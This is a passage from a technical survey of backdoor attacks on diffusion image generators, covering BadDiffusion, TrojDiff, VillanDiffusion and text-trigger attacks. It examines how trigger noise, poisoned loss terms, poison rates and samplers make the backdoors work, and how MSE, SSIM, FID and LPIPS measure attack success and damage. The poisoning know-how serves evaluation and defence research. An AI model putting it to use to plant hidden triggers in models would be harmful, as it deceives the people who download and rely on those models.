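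The attack with horses as the target failed completely at 20,000 training steps, but its success rate under DDIM reached 85.9% at 50,000 steps and levelled off at around 100,000.

### One pixel at the final noise step

Take a pixel that is white in the trigger, with value 1, and black in the target, with value −1. After the last of 1,000 steps, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.006 and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is practically 1. BadDiffusion then gives the pixel a mean of

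$$0.006\times(-1) + 0.994\times 1 \approx 0.99$$

and a standard deviation of 1. For TrojDiff with $\gamma = 0.6$, $\mu$ is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$, so the mean is

$$0.006\times(-1) + 1\times 0.4 \approx 0.39$$

and the standard deviation is 0.6. The small remainder of the target is negligible, and in practice sampling starts from these values:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0 | 1 |
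| BadDiffusion | 1 | 1 |
| TrojDiff | 0.4 | 0.6 |

BadDiffusion shifts the mean of the noise without changing its spread, while TrojDiff shifts the mean less and also reduces the spread. In the first backward step, where $\beta_t$ is 0.02, BadDiffusion's network removes about 0.010 of the trigger from this pixel through its noise estimate, and TrojDiff's sampler removes about 0.004 directly.

The network can detect the trigger from a whole pattern of pixels but not from a single pixel, because ordinary noise in one pixel exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. A 14-by-14 box contains 196 pixels, and the average of ordinary noise across them has a standard deviation of only 0.07. If the trigger raises all of them by 1, their average shifts by 14 standard deviations.

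The same arithmetic helps explain why TrojDiff works best at a moderate $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the white pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which is close to ordinary noise. The success rate for horses under DDPM was 83.4% at this setting, down from 90.1% at $\gamma = 0.6$. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the noise looks much like the trigger, and Chen and colleagues found traces of Hello Kitty in the generated images.

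### VillanDiffusion

BadDiffusion's formulas hold for one family of models and one kind of sampler. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, derived a version that covers several of each, and added triggers in the prompt. They start from a general schedule. On clean data, $x_t = A_t x_0 + B_t\epsilon$, where $A_t$ sets how much of the picture remains and $B_t$ how much noise covers it. The backdoored process adds a third schedule $R_t$ for the stamped image:

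$$x'_t = A_t\,y + R_t\,r + B_t\,\epsilon$$

$R_t$ starts near 0 and ends near 1. In DDPM, $A_t$ is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $B_t$ is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and setting $R_t = 1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives BadDiffusion. Score-based models keep $A_t$ constant and increase $B_t$ until noise dominates the image. Given the three schedules, a program can compute numerically how much each step adds, so the attacker doesn't need a new derivation for each model family. TrojDiff does not quite fit the scheme because it uses weaker noise for triggered samples than for clean ones.

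The second generalisation concerns samplers. The DDPM sampler is stochastic, meaning that it adds fresh noise at each step, while many faster samplers, including DPM-Solver and the usual form of DDIM, are deterministic and add none. For the same small step, a deterministic sampler gives the noise estimate half as much weight as a stochastic one does. This is correct for clean noise, but in a BadDiffusion network the estimate also contains the hidden correction $c_t r$, and halving that correction leaves part of the trigger in the picture.

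VillanDiffusion therefore trains the network to report

$$\epsilon + \frac{2}{1+\zeta}\,c_t\,r$$

on poisoned samples, with $\zeta = 1$ for stochastic samplers and $\zeta = 0$ for deterministic ones. The first choice reproduces BadDiffusion's loss and the second doubles the correction. The user's sampler stays as it is, which is a clear advantage over TrojDiff. But the attacker has to choose $\zeta$ during training and so has to guess which kind of sampler the user will run. One framework covers both kinds, but a single trained network is suited to only one.

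For a trigger in the prompt, the starting noise needs no change at all. The training program appends the trigger to a caption, passes the result through the unmodified text encoder, and trains the denoising network to produce the target for it. If $e$ is the encoded caption and $e'$ the encoded caption with the trigger, the loss is

$$\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\right\|^2 + \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t, e')\right\|^2$$

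where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are ordinary noisy versions of the training image and the target. Both terms have equal weight in the experiments and apply to every training image, so half of what the network learns from is triggered.

#### Results with noise triggers

On CIFAR-10, VillanDiffusion reused BadDiffusion's triggers and targets and fine-tuned for 100 epochs. It reports that a poison rate of about 10% is enough for the attack to work. At that rate, the MSE ranged from 0.0004 to 0.04 across the deterministic samplers and the ten trigger-target combinations. At 20%, it was about 0.001 or less in every case. The results for the DDPM sampler are copied from BadDiffusion, so they come from different networks than the rest.

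This evidence is narrower than the number of samplers suggests. With the stop sign trigger and the corner target, UniPC, DEIS and four variants of DPM-Solver have the same FID and MSE at every poison rate, to three digits. Three other samplers share a second set of values. Different algorithms are unlikely to agree this closely on 10,000 images, so some of the results may come from the same computation.

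Results on the other models were more mixed:

- **CelebA-HQ faces.** After 1,500 epochs, a 20% poison rate produced the target with most samplers, but the FID rose by about 25% to 85%. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the damage. There were also outright failures. With the stop sign and the hat at 20%, one variant of DPM-Solver reached an MSE of 0.0012, while UniPC stayed at 0.244, close to the clean model's 0.252.
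- **A latent diffusion model of faces.** This was much harder to backdoor. With the eyeglasses and the cat, the MSE barely moved at poison rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the attack worked only at 90%. The stop sign and the hat needed 70%.
- **A score-based model on CIFAR-10.** Chou and colleagues added extra samples of noise containing only the trigger, without a photograph behind it. They report a success rate of 70% at best for a 12.7% rise in FID, counting an output as a success if its MSE is below a cutoff. The average MSE never fell below 0.10.

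The attack works on each of these models in at least one setting. The CIFAR-10 DDPM is the only one for which there is good evidence that the attack succeeds when just a small share of the samples is poisoned.

#### Results with caption triggers

For the text-to-image tests, Chou and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50,000 steps. They used two captioned datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of 833 Pokémon pictures, with ten triggers and two target images. With the made-up word "mignneko" as the trigger and the cat image as the target, 99.6% of triggered Pokémon prompts and 99.8% of triggered face prompts produced an image with an MSE below the cutoff.

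The word "anonymous" did much worse on the Pokémon captions, where 22.9% of outputs passed the cutoff with the trigger and 17.7% without it. Chou and colleagues trace this to the frozen text encoder. If it gives a caption nearly the same vectors with and without the trigger, the denoising network can't distinguish them and produces the target equally often for both. They measured the cosine similarity between the two encodings and found that the gap between triggered and ordinary outputs narrows as the similarity rises.

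Even for the "mignneko" backdoor, 13.3% of the Pokémon outputs generated without the trigger counted as matches for the target cat image. Either the backdoor activates on ordinary captions, or the cutoff accepts some images that aren't the target.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

BadDiffusion reported an MSE of 0.0000119 with the grey box trigger, the hat target and a 20% poison rate. TrojDiff reported an average of 0.0000125 for the Mickey Mouse target on CIFAR-10. The numbers are almost equal, but they come from different target images, amounts of training and samplers, one of which the attacker had rewritten. Neither paper's definition of MSE specifies whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and that choice alone changes the result by a factor of four.

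FID is also hard to compare across the papers. BadDiffusion's clean CIFAR-10 model scored 14.83, and TrojDiff's scored 3.18. BadDiffusion's best backdoored models have a higher FID than any of TrojDiff's, but that could be due entirely to the difference between the clean models. Comparisons under shared settings came only later, with the BackdoorDM benchmark.

The table lists the main differences between the noise-triggered attacks. Step counts for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion are calculated from their batch size of 128 and the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

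| | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10; CelebA-HQ at 256 pixels | CIFAR-10; CelebA at 64 pixels | CIFAR-10; CelebA-HQ |
| Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 50 epochs, about 19,500 steps | 100,000 steps | 100 epochs, about 39,000 steps |
| Triggered share of training samples on CIFAR-10 | 5% to 90% | About 9% for horses; unclear for the single image | 5% to 90% |
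| Triggers on CIFAR-10 | Grey box, stop sign | Blended Hello Kitty, white square | Grey box, stop sign |
| Starting noise | Shifted, full strength | Shifted, weakened | Shifted, full strength |
| Sampler that activates the backdoor | Ordinary DDPM | Attacker's version of DDPM or DDIM | Ordinary, mostly deterministic |
| Single-image targets on CIFAR-10 | Trigger pattern in two positions, corner, shoe, hat | Mickey Mouse | Same as BadDiffusion |
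| Images behind each CIFAR-10 FID | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| FID of the clean CIFAR-10 generator | 14.83 | 3.18 with DDPM, 4.21 with DDIM | 11.15 to 16.39, depending on the sampler |
| Clean model with similar extra training | Mentioned in a note, not used as the baseline | Used as the baseline | None reported |

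## How is closeness to a fixed target image measured?

When the target is one particular picture, an evaluator can compare it with each triggered output pixel by pixel, without a judge. The usual measure is mean squared error (MSE). If $\hat y$ is the generated image, $y$ the target and $n$ the number of values in each, then

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat y_i - y_i\right)^2$$

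A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 3,072. An exact copy scores 0.

MSE does not depend on how the errors are arranged. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an MSE of 0.02 could come from a small blot, with about 20 of the 1,024 pixels black instead of white, or from grain across the whole picture. MSE also penalises small shifts. A perfect hat one pixel too far to the left has errors along its edges, although anyone would recognise it as the target.

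### The pixel scale

Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Programs rescale these to run from 0 to 1 or, inside most diffusion models, from −1 to 1. The second scale turns a value $v$ into $2v-1$, which doubles every difference and so quadruples its square:

$$\left[(2\hat y_i - 1) - (2y_i - 1)\right]^2 = 4\left(\hat y_i - y_i\right)^2$$

The same pair of images can have an MSE of 0.02 or 0.08, depending on the scale of the pixel values. Readers can't compare MSEs across papers unless each paper gives its scale.

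Readers can sometimes infer the pixel scale from the reported results. The average MSE between a model's outputs and any fixed image can't be lower than the variance of the outputs' pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs, that variance is about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1. In Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion experiments, the clean generator had an MSE of 0.106 against the corner target. This is below 0.25, so if the generator's images vary about as much as the photographs do, the scale must run from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues don't state a scale for their benchmark, BackdoorDM.

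### Structural similarity

Some papers also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004. It compares two images within small windows. If $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses in a window, $\sigma^2_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma^2_y$ the variances, and $\sigma_{\hat y y}$ the covariance, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_{\hat y}\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{\hat y y} + C_2)}{(\mu_{\hat y}^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_{\hat y}^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

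The program averages this value over all windows. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The constants prevent division by zero. They are usually $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of pixel values.

SSIM drops only slightly when brightness shifts, but sharply when noise is added to a plain background. Raising a window's average brightness from 0.5 to 0.6, or about 25 grey levels out of 255, leaves an SSIM of 0.98 if nothing else changes. Where the target is completely flat, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, less than 8 grey levels, halves the score while adding only 0.0009 to the MSE.

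MSE and SSIM can rank attacks differently. In Chou and colleagues' VillanDiffusion experiments with the stop sign trigger, a 10% poison rate and the UniPC sampler, the hat target had a worse MSE than the corner target (0.0123 against 0.0091) but a better SSIM (0.92 against 0.75). The plain background that fills most of the corner target may explain this.

SSIM also depends on the pixel scale, and less predictably than MSE does. On the scale from −1 to 1, the averages 0.5 and 0.6 become 0 and 0.2, and the SSIM of the brightened window drops from 0.98 to 0.01. The formula only makes sense for values that start at 0.

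### What an average hides

Both BadDiffusion and BackdoorDM report the MSE averaged over 10,000 triggered outputs. That is enough images for a precise average, but very different sets of outputs can have the same average. Suppose the average is 0.02, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and a complete failure scores 0.235, which is typical for the hat target. Then 8.5% of the images may have failed completely while the rest are exact copies of the target, since $0.085 \times 0.235 \approx 0.02$. Or every image may have a typical pixel error of $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$, or 36 grey levels out of 255.

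| | 8.5% fail, the rest are exact | Every image is off by 36 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MSE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Median MSE | 0 | 0.02 |
| Share of images below 0.01 | 91.5% | 0% |
| Share of images below 0.03 | 91.5% | 100% |

In the first case, an attacker gets a perfect copy more than 90% of the time and can try again after a failure, while in the second case they never get one.

The last two rows are success rates like those in VillanDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues. The threshold hardly affects the rate when each output either copies the target or clearly differs from it, but it determines the rate when all outputs are slightly off. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the threshold.

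The average MSE is worth reporting even when success is measured with a threshold. VillanDiffusion's 70% success rate on the score-based model came with an average MSE of at least 0.10. If the successes had been exact copies, the other 30% would have to average at least 0.33, but a clean DDPM has an MSE of only 0.241 against the same hat target. So either many of the successes were inexact, or the failures were even further from the target than the clean DDPM's images.

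SSIM can help to distinguish the two patterns. If every output is either an exact copy or an unrelated picture, the share of failures is roughly the average MSE divided by the clean model's MSE, and also roughly 1 minus the average SSIM. The VillanDiffusion paper lists both measures for BadDiffusion with the stop sign trigger and the hat target:

| Poison rate | MSE | SSIM | Failures implied by MSE | Failures implied by SSIM |
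|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0799 | 0.652 | 33% | 35% |
| 10% | 0.0043 | 0.980 | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The two estimates agree closely at both poison rates, so most outputs were probably either good copies or complete failures. Grain spread evenly over every image would have produced a much lower SSIM at the 10% rate. But these figures are averages over three training runs as well as over images, so a failure rate of a third could mean that each network failed on a third of its images or that one of the three networks never learned the backdoor.

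Evaluators would do better to publish the distribution of MSE for each trained network, or at least the median and the share of images below a stated threshold. They should also report a clean model's MSE on the same triggered noise, because it depends heavily on the target. For example, an MSE of 0.07 is about two thirds of the clean model's score against the corner target, but only a fifth of its score against the shoe.

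Very low averages are less ambiguous. If a complete failure scores 0.235, an average of 0.0001 means that at most four of 10,000 images failed completely. But differences between such low scores hardly matter. An MSE of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical error of 2.6 grey levels, and rounding an image to whole grey levels alone produces an MSE of about 0.000001.

### Poison rates in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues retrained the noise-triggered attacks at several poison rates. BadDiffusion's MSE fell from 0.02 at a 10% poison rate, the ambiguous average from the example above, to 0.0000263 at 30%. The lower figure is unambiguous because, if a complete failure scores about 0.235, at most one of the 10,000 images can have failed.

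TrojDiff's MSE stayed at 0.07 at every poison rate, whereas the original TrojDiff paper reported about 0.00001 for its Mickey Mouse target on CIFAR-10. The two values differ by a factor of several thousand, and a difference in pixel scale could explain only a factor of four.

If the network had seen too few triggered samples, the MSE should have fallen as the poison rate rose, so the cause is more likely something that stayed the same at every rate. The sampler might leave a fixed remnant of the trigger in each image, or the program might process the target differently for training and scoring, but both explanations are guesses. The distribution of per-image errors would help test them, since either fault should give every image a similar error, whereas a mixture of copies and failures would produce two clusters.

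These figures come from the first version of the benchmark, dated February 2025. Lin and colleagues revised the paper that July, and it appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in the year.

### How the sampler changes the score

The same network can score almost perfectly with one sampler and fail completely with another. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues compared their attack with BadDiffusion under four deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise. They used the stop sign trigger, the hat target, and poison rates of 20% and 50%. The table gives the MSE at the 20% poison rate.

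| Sampler | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| UniPC | 0.235 | 0.0000996 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.235 | 0.0000996 |
| DDIM | 0.236 | 0.0000389 |
| PNDM | 0.236 | 0.0000722 |

A clean model scores 0.241, so BadDiffusion had almost no effect under these samplers. Raising the poison rate to 50% made no real difference. But the backdoor is still in the weights, and someone who switches back to the DDPM sampler can activate it.

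This happens because a deterministic sampler gives the network's noise estimate half the weight that DDPM does, so at each step it removes only half as much of BadDiffusion's trigger as it should.

More generally, if the attacker trains for $\zeta_{\text{train}}$ and the user runs $\zeta_{\text{use}}$ (1 for stochastic samplers, 0 for deterministic ones), each step removes the following fraction of the trigger it should remove:

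$$\frac{1+\zeta_{\text{use}}}{1+\zeta_{\text{train}}}$$

A VillanDiffusion network trained for deterministic samplers has the opposite problem under DDPM, which removes twice as much of the trigger as it should. In both cases, the network soon receives inputs with the wrong amount of trigger for that stage. It never saw such inputs in training, which probably makes the errors grow.

BadDiffusion's results with another target suggest that some of the trigger does remain. When the target was the stop sign itself, in the same position as in the trigger, BadDiffusion's MSE under the deterministic samplers was 0.126 to 0.131, below the clean model's 0.148. A leftover trigger would look like a faint copy of this target, which would lower the MSE even though the backdoor had failed.

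DDIM allows a more direct test because it has a setting, $\eta$, for the amount of fresh noise. At 0 it adds none, and at 1 it adds as much as DDPM. Chou and colleagues varied this setting for both attacks. These are the results for the hat target at a 20% poison rate:

| $\eta$ | BadDiffusion MSE | BadDiffusion SSIM | VillanDiffusion MSE | VillanDiffusion SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.006 | 0.000039 | 1.00 |
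| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.006 | 0.0000035 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.985 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.514 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.0002 | 0.179 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.917 | 0.146 | 0.058 |

The ranking of the two attacks reverses, as the theory predicts. (One sentence in the paper's main text states the result backwards, but the appendix matches the table.) BadDiffusion still fails completely at $\eta = 0.8$ and works only at 1, while VillanDiffusion works with a little fresh noise but deteriorates with more.

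The two attacks also seem to fail in different ways. At $\eta = 1$, BadDiffusion's MSE and SSIM both imply that about 8% of its outputs were complete failures. For VillanDiffusion, the same calculation gives 61% from the MSE and 94% from the SSIM, so its outputs can't all be either exact copies or ordinary pictures. Many may be damaged versions of the target, which could result from removing too much of the trigger.

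Scores also vary among deterministic samplers when the backdoor is weak. At a 10% poison rate, VillanDiffusion's MSE for the hat was 0.012 under UniPC and 0.031 under DDIM. At 30%, DDIM had the lower MSE, but both errors were too small to see.

When the model repairs damaged pictures, the type of damage can matter more than the sampler. For VillanDiffusion with the shoe target and a 20% poison rate, the MSE under UniPC was 0.0013 for pictures degraded by noise but 0.032 for pictures with a box missing. Three other samplers gave similar results. Perhaps the missing box sometimes covered part of the trigger.

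BackdoorDM found the same weakness in BadDiffusion, whose MSE rose from 0.02 to 0.36 after a switch to DDIM. This is higher than the clean model's score against any of the five CIFAR-10 targets in the original experiments, so the attack probably failed completely, although a different target or pixel scale could also raise the number. TrojDiff, which has its own version of DDIM, stayed at 0.07. Neither the sampler nor the poison rate changed that score, so the 0.07 seems somewhat more likely to come from an error in how the program prepares or compares the target than from a fault in one sampler.

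VillanDiffusion scored 0.14 in BackdoorDM under three deterministic samplers, DPM-Solver, UniPC and Heun. Its own paper reported less than 0.0001 for the hat under DPM-Solver and UniPC. For the benchmark, Lin and colleagues trained VillanDiffusion for stochastic samplers, which may explain the difference. That setting gives it the same loss as BadDiffusion and should make it fail in the same way. If this is the reason, the 0.14 reflects a mismatch between training and sampling, and a network trained for deterministic samplers might do far better in the same test.

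## How is damage to ordinary outputs measured?

Evaluators compare a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones, because ordinary outputs have no target image. A face generator that starts from clean noise, for example, may produce any face. With text-to-image models, evaluators can also compare a picture with its prompt and with the picture that a clean model generates from the same prompt and noise.

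### Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual measure for a whole set is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. An evaluator passes every picture through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label. Let $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ be the mean and covariance of these features over the real pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ the same for the generated ones. Then

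$$\mathrm{FID} = \left\|\mu_r-\mu_g\right\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\left(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages of the two sets, and the second compares how their features vary and how they vary together. With only one feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

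For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the FID formula gives $(0 - 1)^2 + (1 - 2)^2 = 2$. Despite its name, FID is a squared distance.

The FID formula uses only means and covariances, so two quite different sets can have an FID of 0. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half has the same mean and standard deviation as one with a standard normal distribution.

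### What changes FID besides the model

The number of pictures matters because the mean and covariance estimated from a finite sample are never exactly right, and the errors count toward the FID. Suppose a perfect generator has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator knows the real distribution exactly. The FID should be 0, but it averages about 0.26 with 10,000 generated pictures and about 0.05 with 50,000. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2020) showed that the size of this bias also depends on the generator, so FID can rank two models in the wrong order even when both are scored on the same number of pictures.

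FID also depends on which real pictures are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 generator had an FID of 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. Part of that gap is probably due to sample size again, since the test set has only 10,000 pictures.

Image processing affects the score because Inception expects images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the much smaller CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that JPEG compression and the choice of resizing software can change the score noticeably.

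The choice of sampler changes the generated images and therefore their score. Chou and colleagues report that the clean CIFAR-10 generator in the BadDiffusion experiments scored 14.83 with the DDPM sampler, 16.3 with DDIM and 13.0 with DPM-Solver.

BadDiffusion computes FID from 10,000 generated pictures and TrojDiff from 50,000, which is one reason their scores can't be ranked against each other. Sample size probably doesn't explain the whole gap between their clean generators, which scored 14.83 and 3.18. Ho and colleagues' FID rose by only about two points when they switched to a reference set of 10,000 pictures. Because FID treats the generated and reference sets symmetrically, using fewer generated pictures should have a similar effect.

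The downloaded weights may explain some of the rest. Developers often publish a running average of a diffusion model's weights, which tends to produce better images than the weights from the last training step. The name of the CelebA-HQ generator that Chou and colleagues downloaded includes "ema", the usual abbreviation for such an average, but the name of their CIFAR-10 generator doesn't.

### The fine-tuning baseline

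An attacker who fine-tunes a published model both plants the backdoor and trains the model further. To separate the effects of the two, an evaluator needs a clean model that has had the same amount of extra training. In the TrojDiff experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the published CIFAR-10 generator on clean data with the same learning rate as in the attack. The FIDs below for the backdoored models are averages over the two triggers.

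| CIFAR-10 generator | FID with DDPM | FID with DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | 3.18 | 4.21 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 4.60 | 4.25 |
| Backdoored, target: horses | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Backdoored, target: handwritten 8 | 4.80 | 4.82 |
| Backdoored, target: Mickey Mouse | 4.61 | 4.39 |

With DDPM, the horse attack's FID is 1.54 higher than the published model's. Harmless fine-tuning accounts for 1.42 of this, or 92%. An evaluator who used the published model as the baseline would blame the backdoor for damage that almost any further training would have caused.

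Fine-tuning hurt the model because the published weights were unusually good. When Chen and colleagues trained a generator from scratch with the same code for 800,000 steps, it only reached an FID of 5.23. Over a fine-tuning run of the same length, the published model's FID rose towards that value, and the backdoored model's FID rose in nearly the same way.

With DDIM, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning added only 0.04, and the attack with the digit as its target added another 0.57. The choice of sampler can therefore determine whether the same weights look damaged or nearly untouched.

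Chen and colleagues suggest that a whole class of images takes up more of the network's capacity than a single image, which would explain why the Mickey Mouse target did the least harm with DDPM. The CelebA results don't support this, because the Mickey Mouse target had the highest average FID of the three targets there under both samplers.

The right baseline also depends on the question. A user choosing between two files cares about the full difference between 3.18 and 4.72, whatever caused it.

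### Why poisoning sometimes seems to improve FID

Most of BadDiffusion's backdoored models had a better FID than the original generator's 14.83. It would be odd if stop signs and hats in the training data taught a network to draw better frogs and lorries, and the results at different stages of training point to another cause. These are the FIDs for the grey box trigger and the hat target:

| Poison rate | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
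|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.85 | 14.94 | 12.27 | 10.99 | 8.65 |
| 20% | 18.10 | 16.11 | 15.09 | 11.95 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 18.93 | 21.74 | 15.45 | 13.43 | 10.82 |

After ten epochs, all three models were worse than the original. They overtook it only with more training, so the extra training improved the pictures in this setting. The poison made them worse, since models with higher poison rates had higher FID at every stage. With the stop sign trigger, the poison rate made little difference.

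Comparison with a model fine-tuned without a backdoor would settle the matter, and Chou and colleagues trained one for 50 epochs. They report its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the original model, but lower FID is better, and 28.59 is nearly twice the original's 14.83. The figure may be a misprint for 8.59, which would be better than the original's score and about the same as the backdoored models' scores, but this is only a guess.

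Some backdoored models have a better (lower) FID than even the proper baseline. On CelebA with DDPM, the harmlessly fine-tuned model in the TrojDiff paper scored 5.88, and five of the six backdoored models scored between 5.43 and 5.86. With DDIM, where the baseline scored 6.29, changing only the trigger in the attack targeting smiling faces with makeup moved the FID from 5.40 to 6.75. Training is partly random, so two harmless runs would also differ somewhat. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a half-point rise or fall comes from the backdoor.

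### Clean prompts in text-to-image models

Evaluators usually compute FID for a text-to-image model by generating pictures from the captions of a photograph collection such as MS-COCO and comparing them with the photographs. This measures whether the pictures as a group look like the photographs, but not whether each one matches its prompt. If the same pictures were shuffled among the captions, the FID would not change.

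The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The CLIP model turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them, usually multiplied by 100. Some papers also have a vision-language model answer questions about the pictures.

The third measure, LPIPS, compares two individual pictures. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A program passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features at several layers:

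$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(f^l_{hw}(x)-f^l_{hw}(y)\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $f^l_{hw}$ is the normalised feature vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ contains weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0. To measure utility, the evaluator gives a clean model and a backdoored model the same prompt and starting noise, so that any difference between the pictures comes from the models.

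The three measures respond differently to different changes:

| Change in the backdoored model | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pictures for the wrong prompts | Unchanged | Worse | Higher |
| Slight grain over every picture | Worse | Little change | Higher |
| Different pictures that are just as good | Little change | Little change | Higher |

LPIPS is the most sensitive metric, but it can't distinguish damage from harmless change. FID and the CLIP score can show that the images got worse, but they miss many changes that don't affect the average.

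Two attacks in the first version of BackdoorDM show that attacks with similar FID and CLIP scores can have very different LPIPS scores. The first is a version of the Personalization attack that uses textual inversion to bind a new meaning to a trigger word. The second is BadT2I with an object as its target. Lin and colleagues report an FID of 18.44 for the first and 17.95 for the second, with almost equal CLIP scores on clean prompts. But LPIPS is 0.0055 for the first and 0.2133 for the second, nearly forty times as high.

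The difference makes sense because BadT2I retrains the denoising network, which affects every prompt, while textual inversion changes only the vector for the trigger word. With textual inversion, a prompt without that word is therefore processed almost exactly as before.

The benchmark doesn't list an FID for the clean model. But if the textual-inversion backdoor leaves clean pictures nearly unchanged, as its low LPIPS suggests, its FID of 18.44 should be close to the clean model's. BadT2I's FID of 17.95 would then be slightly better than the clean model's, even though its pictures changed far more.

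Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared seven text-triggered attacks, including their own, SemBD. They computed FID on 5,000 MS-COCO captions. These are the results on clean prompts:

| Model | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.49 | 26.44 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling | 24.81 | 26.92 | 0.18 |
| EvilEdit | 24.21 | 26.82 | 0.19 |
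| BadT2I | 24.43 | 27.09 | 0.23 |
| SemBD | 23.83 | 25.32 | 0.33 |
| Personalization | 24.43 | 25.15 | 0.47 |
| IBA | 48.70 | 15.85 | 0.55 |
| VillanDiffusion | 24.48 | 26.45 | 0.67 |

VillanDiffusion matches the clean model almost exactly on FID and CLIP score, but it has the highest LPIPS, meaning its images differ most from the clean model's. IBA, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, did serious damage but has a lower LPIPS than VillanDiffusion. Judging by LPIPS alone would therefore identify the wrong model as the most damaged. The paper attributes IBA's poor scores to its changes to the text encoder, but that can't be the whole reason, because Rickrolling also changes the encoder and has the lowest LPIPS of all.

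LPIPS also almost stops rising once the pictures are different enough. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues increased the share of weights deleted from their SemBD model from 50% to 90%, its FID rose from 47.53 to 64.48, but its LPIPS rose only from 0.58 to 0.59.

Like FID, LPIPS needs a fine-tuning baseline. The clean model's 0.00 in the table comes from comparing the model with itself, so it doesn't show how much harmless training would change the pictures. VillanDiffusion's 0.67 might come mostly from training on new captions and pictures, or from starting with a different version of Stable Diffusion. Comparison with a harmless adapter trained on the same data for as long would show how much of the 0.67 comes from the backdoor.

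The same attack can also score differently depending on its set-up. Personalization has an LPIPS of 0.47 here but 0.0055 in BackdoorDM's textual-inversion version. The higher score may come from the version of the attack that fine-tunes the model itself.

### Proposed replacements for FID

FID has deeper problems than its sensitivity to sample size. It relies on features that the Inception network learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that selecting generated images to match the real set's mix of ImageNet labels lowers FID without improving the images. Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models*, compared common metrics with human judgements and found that FID does not reflect how realistic people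 find diffusion models' outputs. They recommend replacing Inception's features with those of DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

Other proposals replace the formula as well. Bińkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance. It uses a function $k$ that measures the similarity of two feature vectors, and computes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[k(y,y')\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,y)\right]$$

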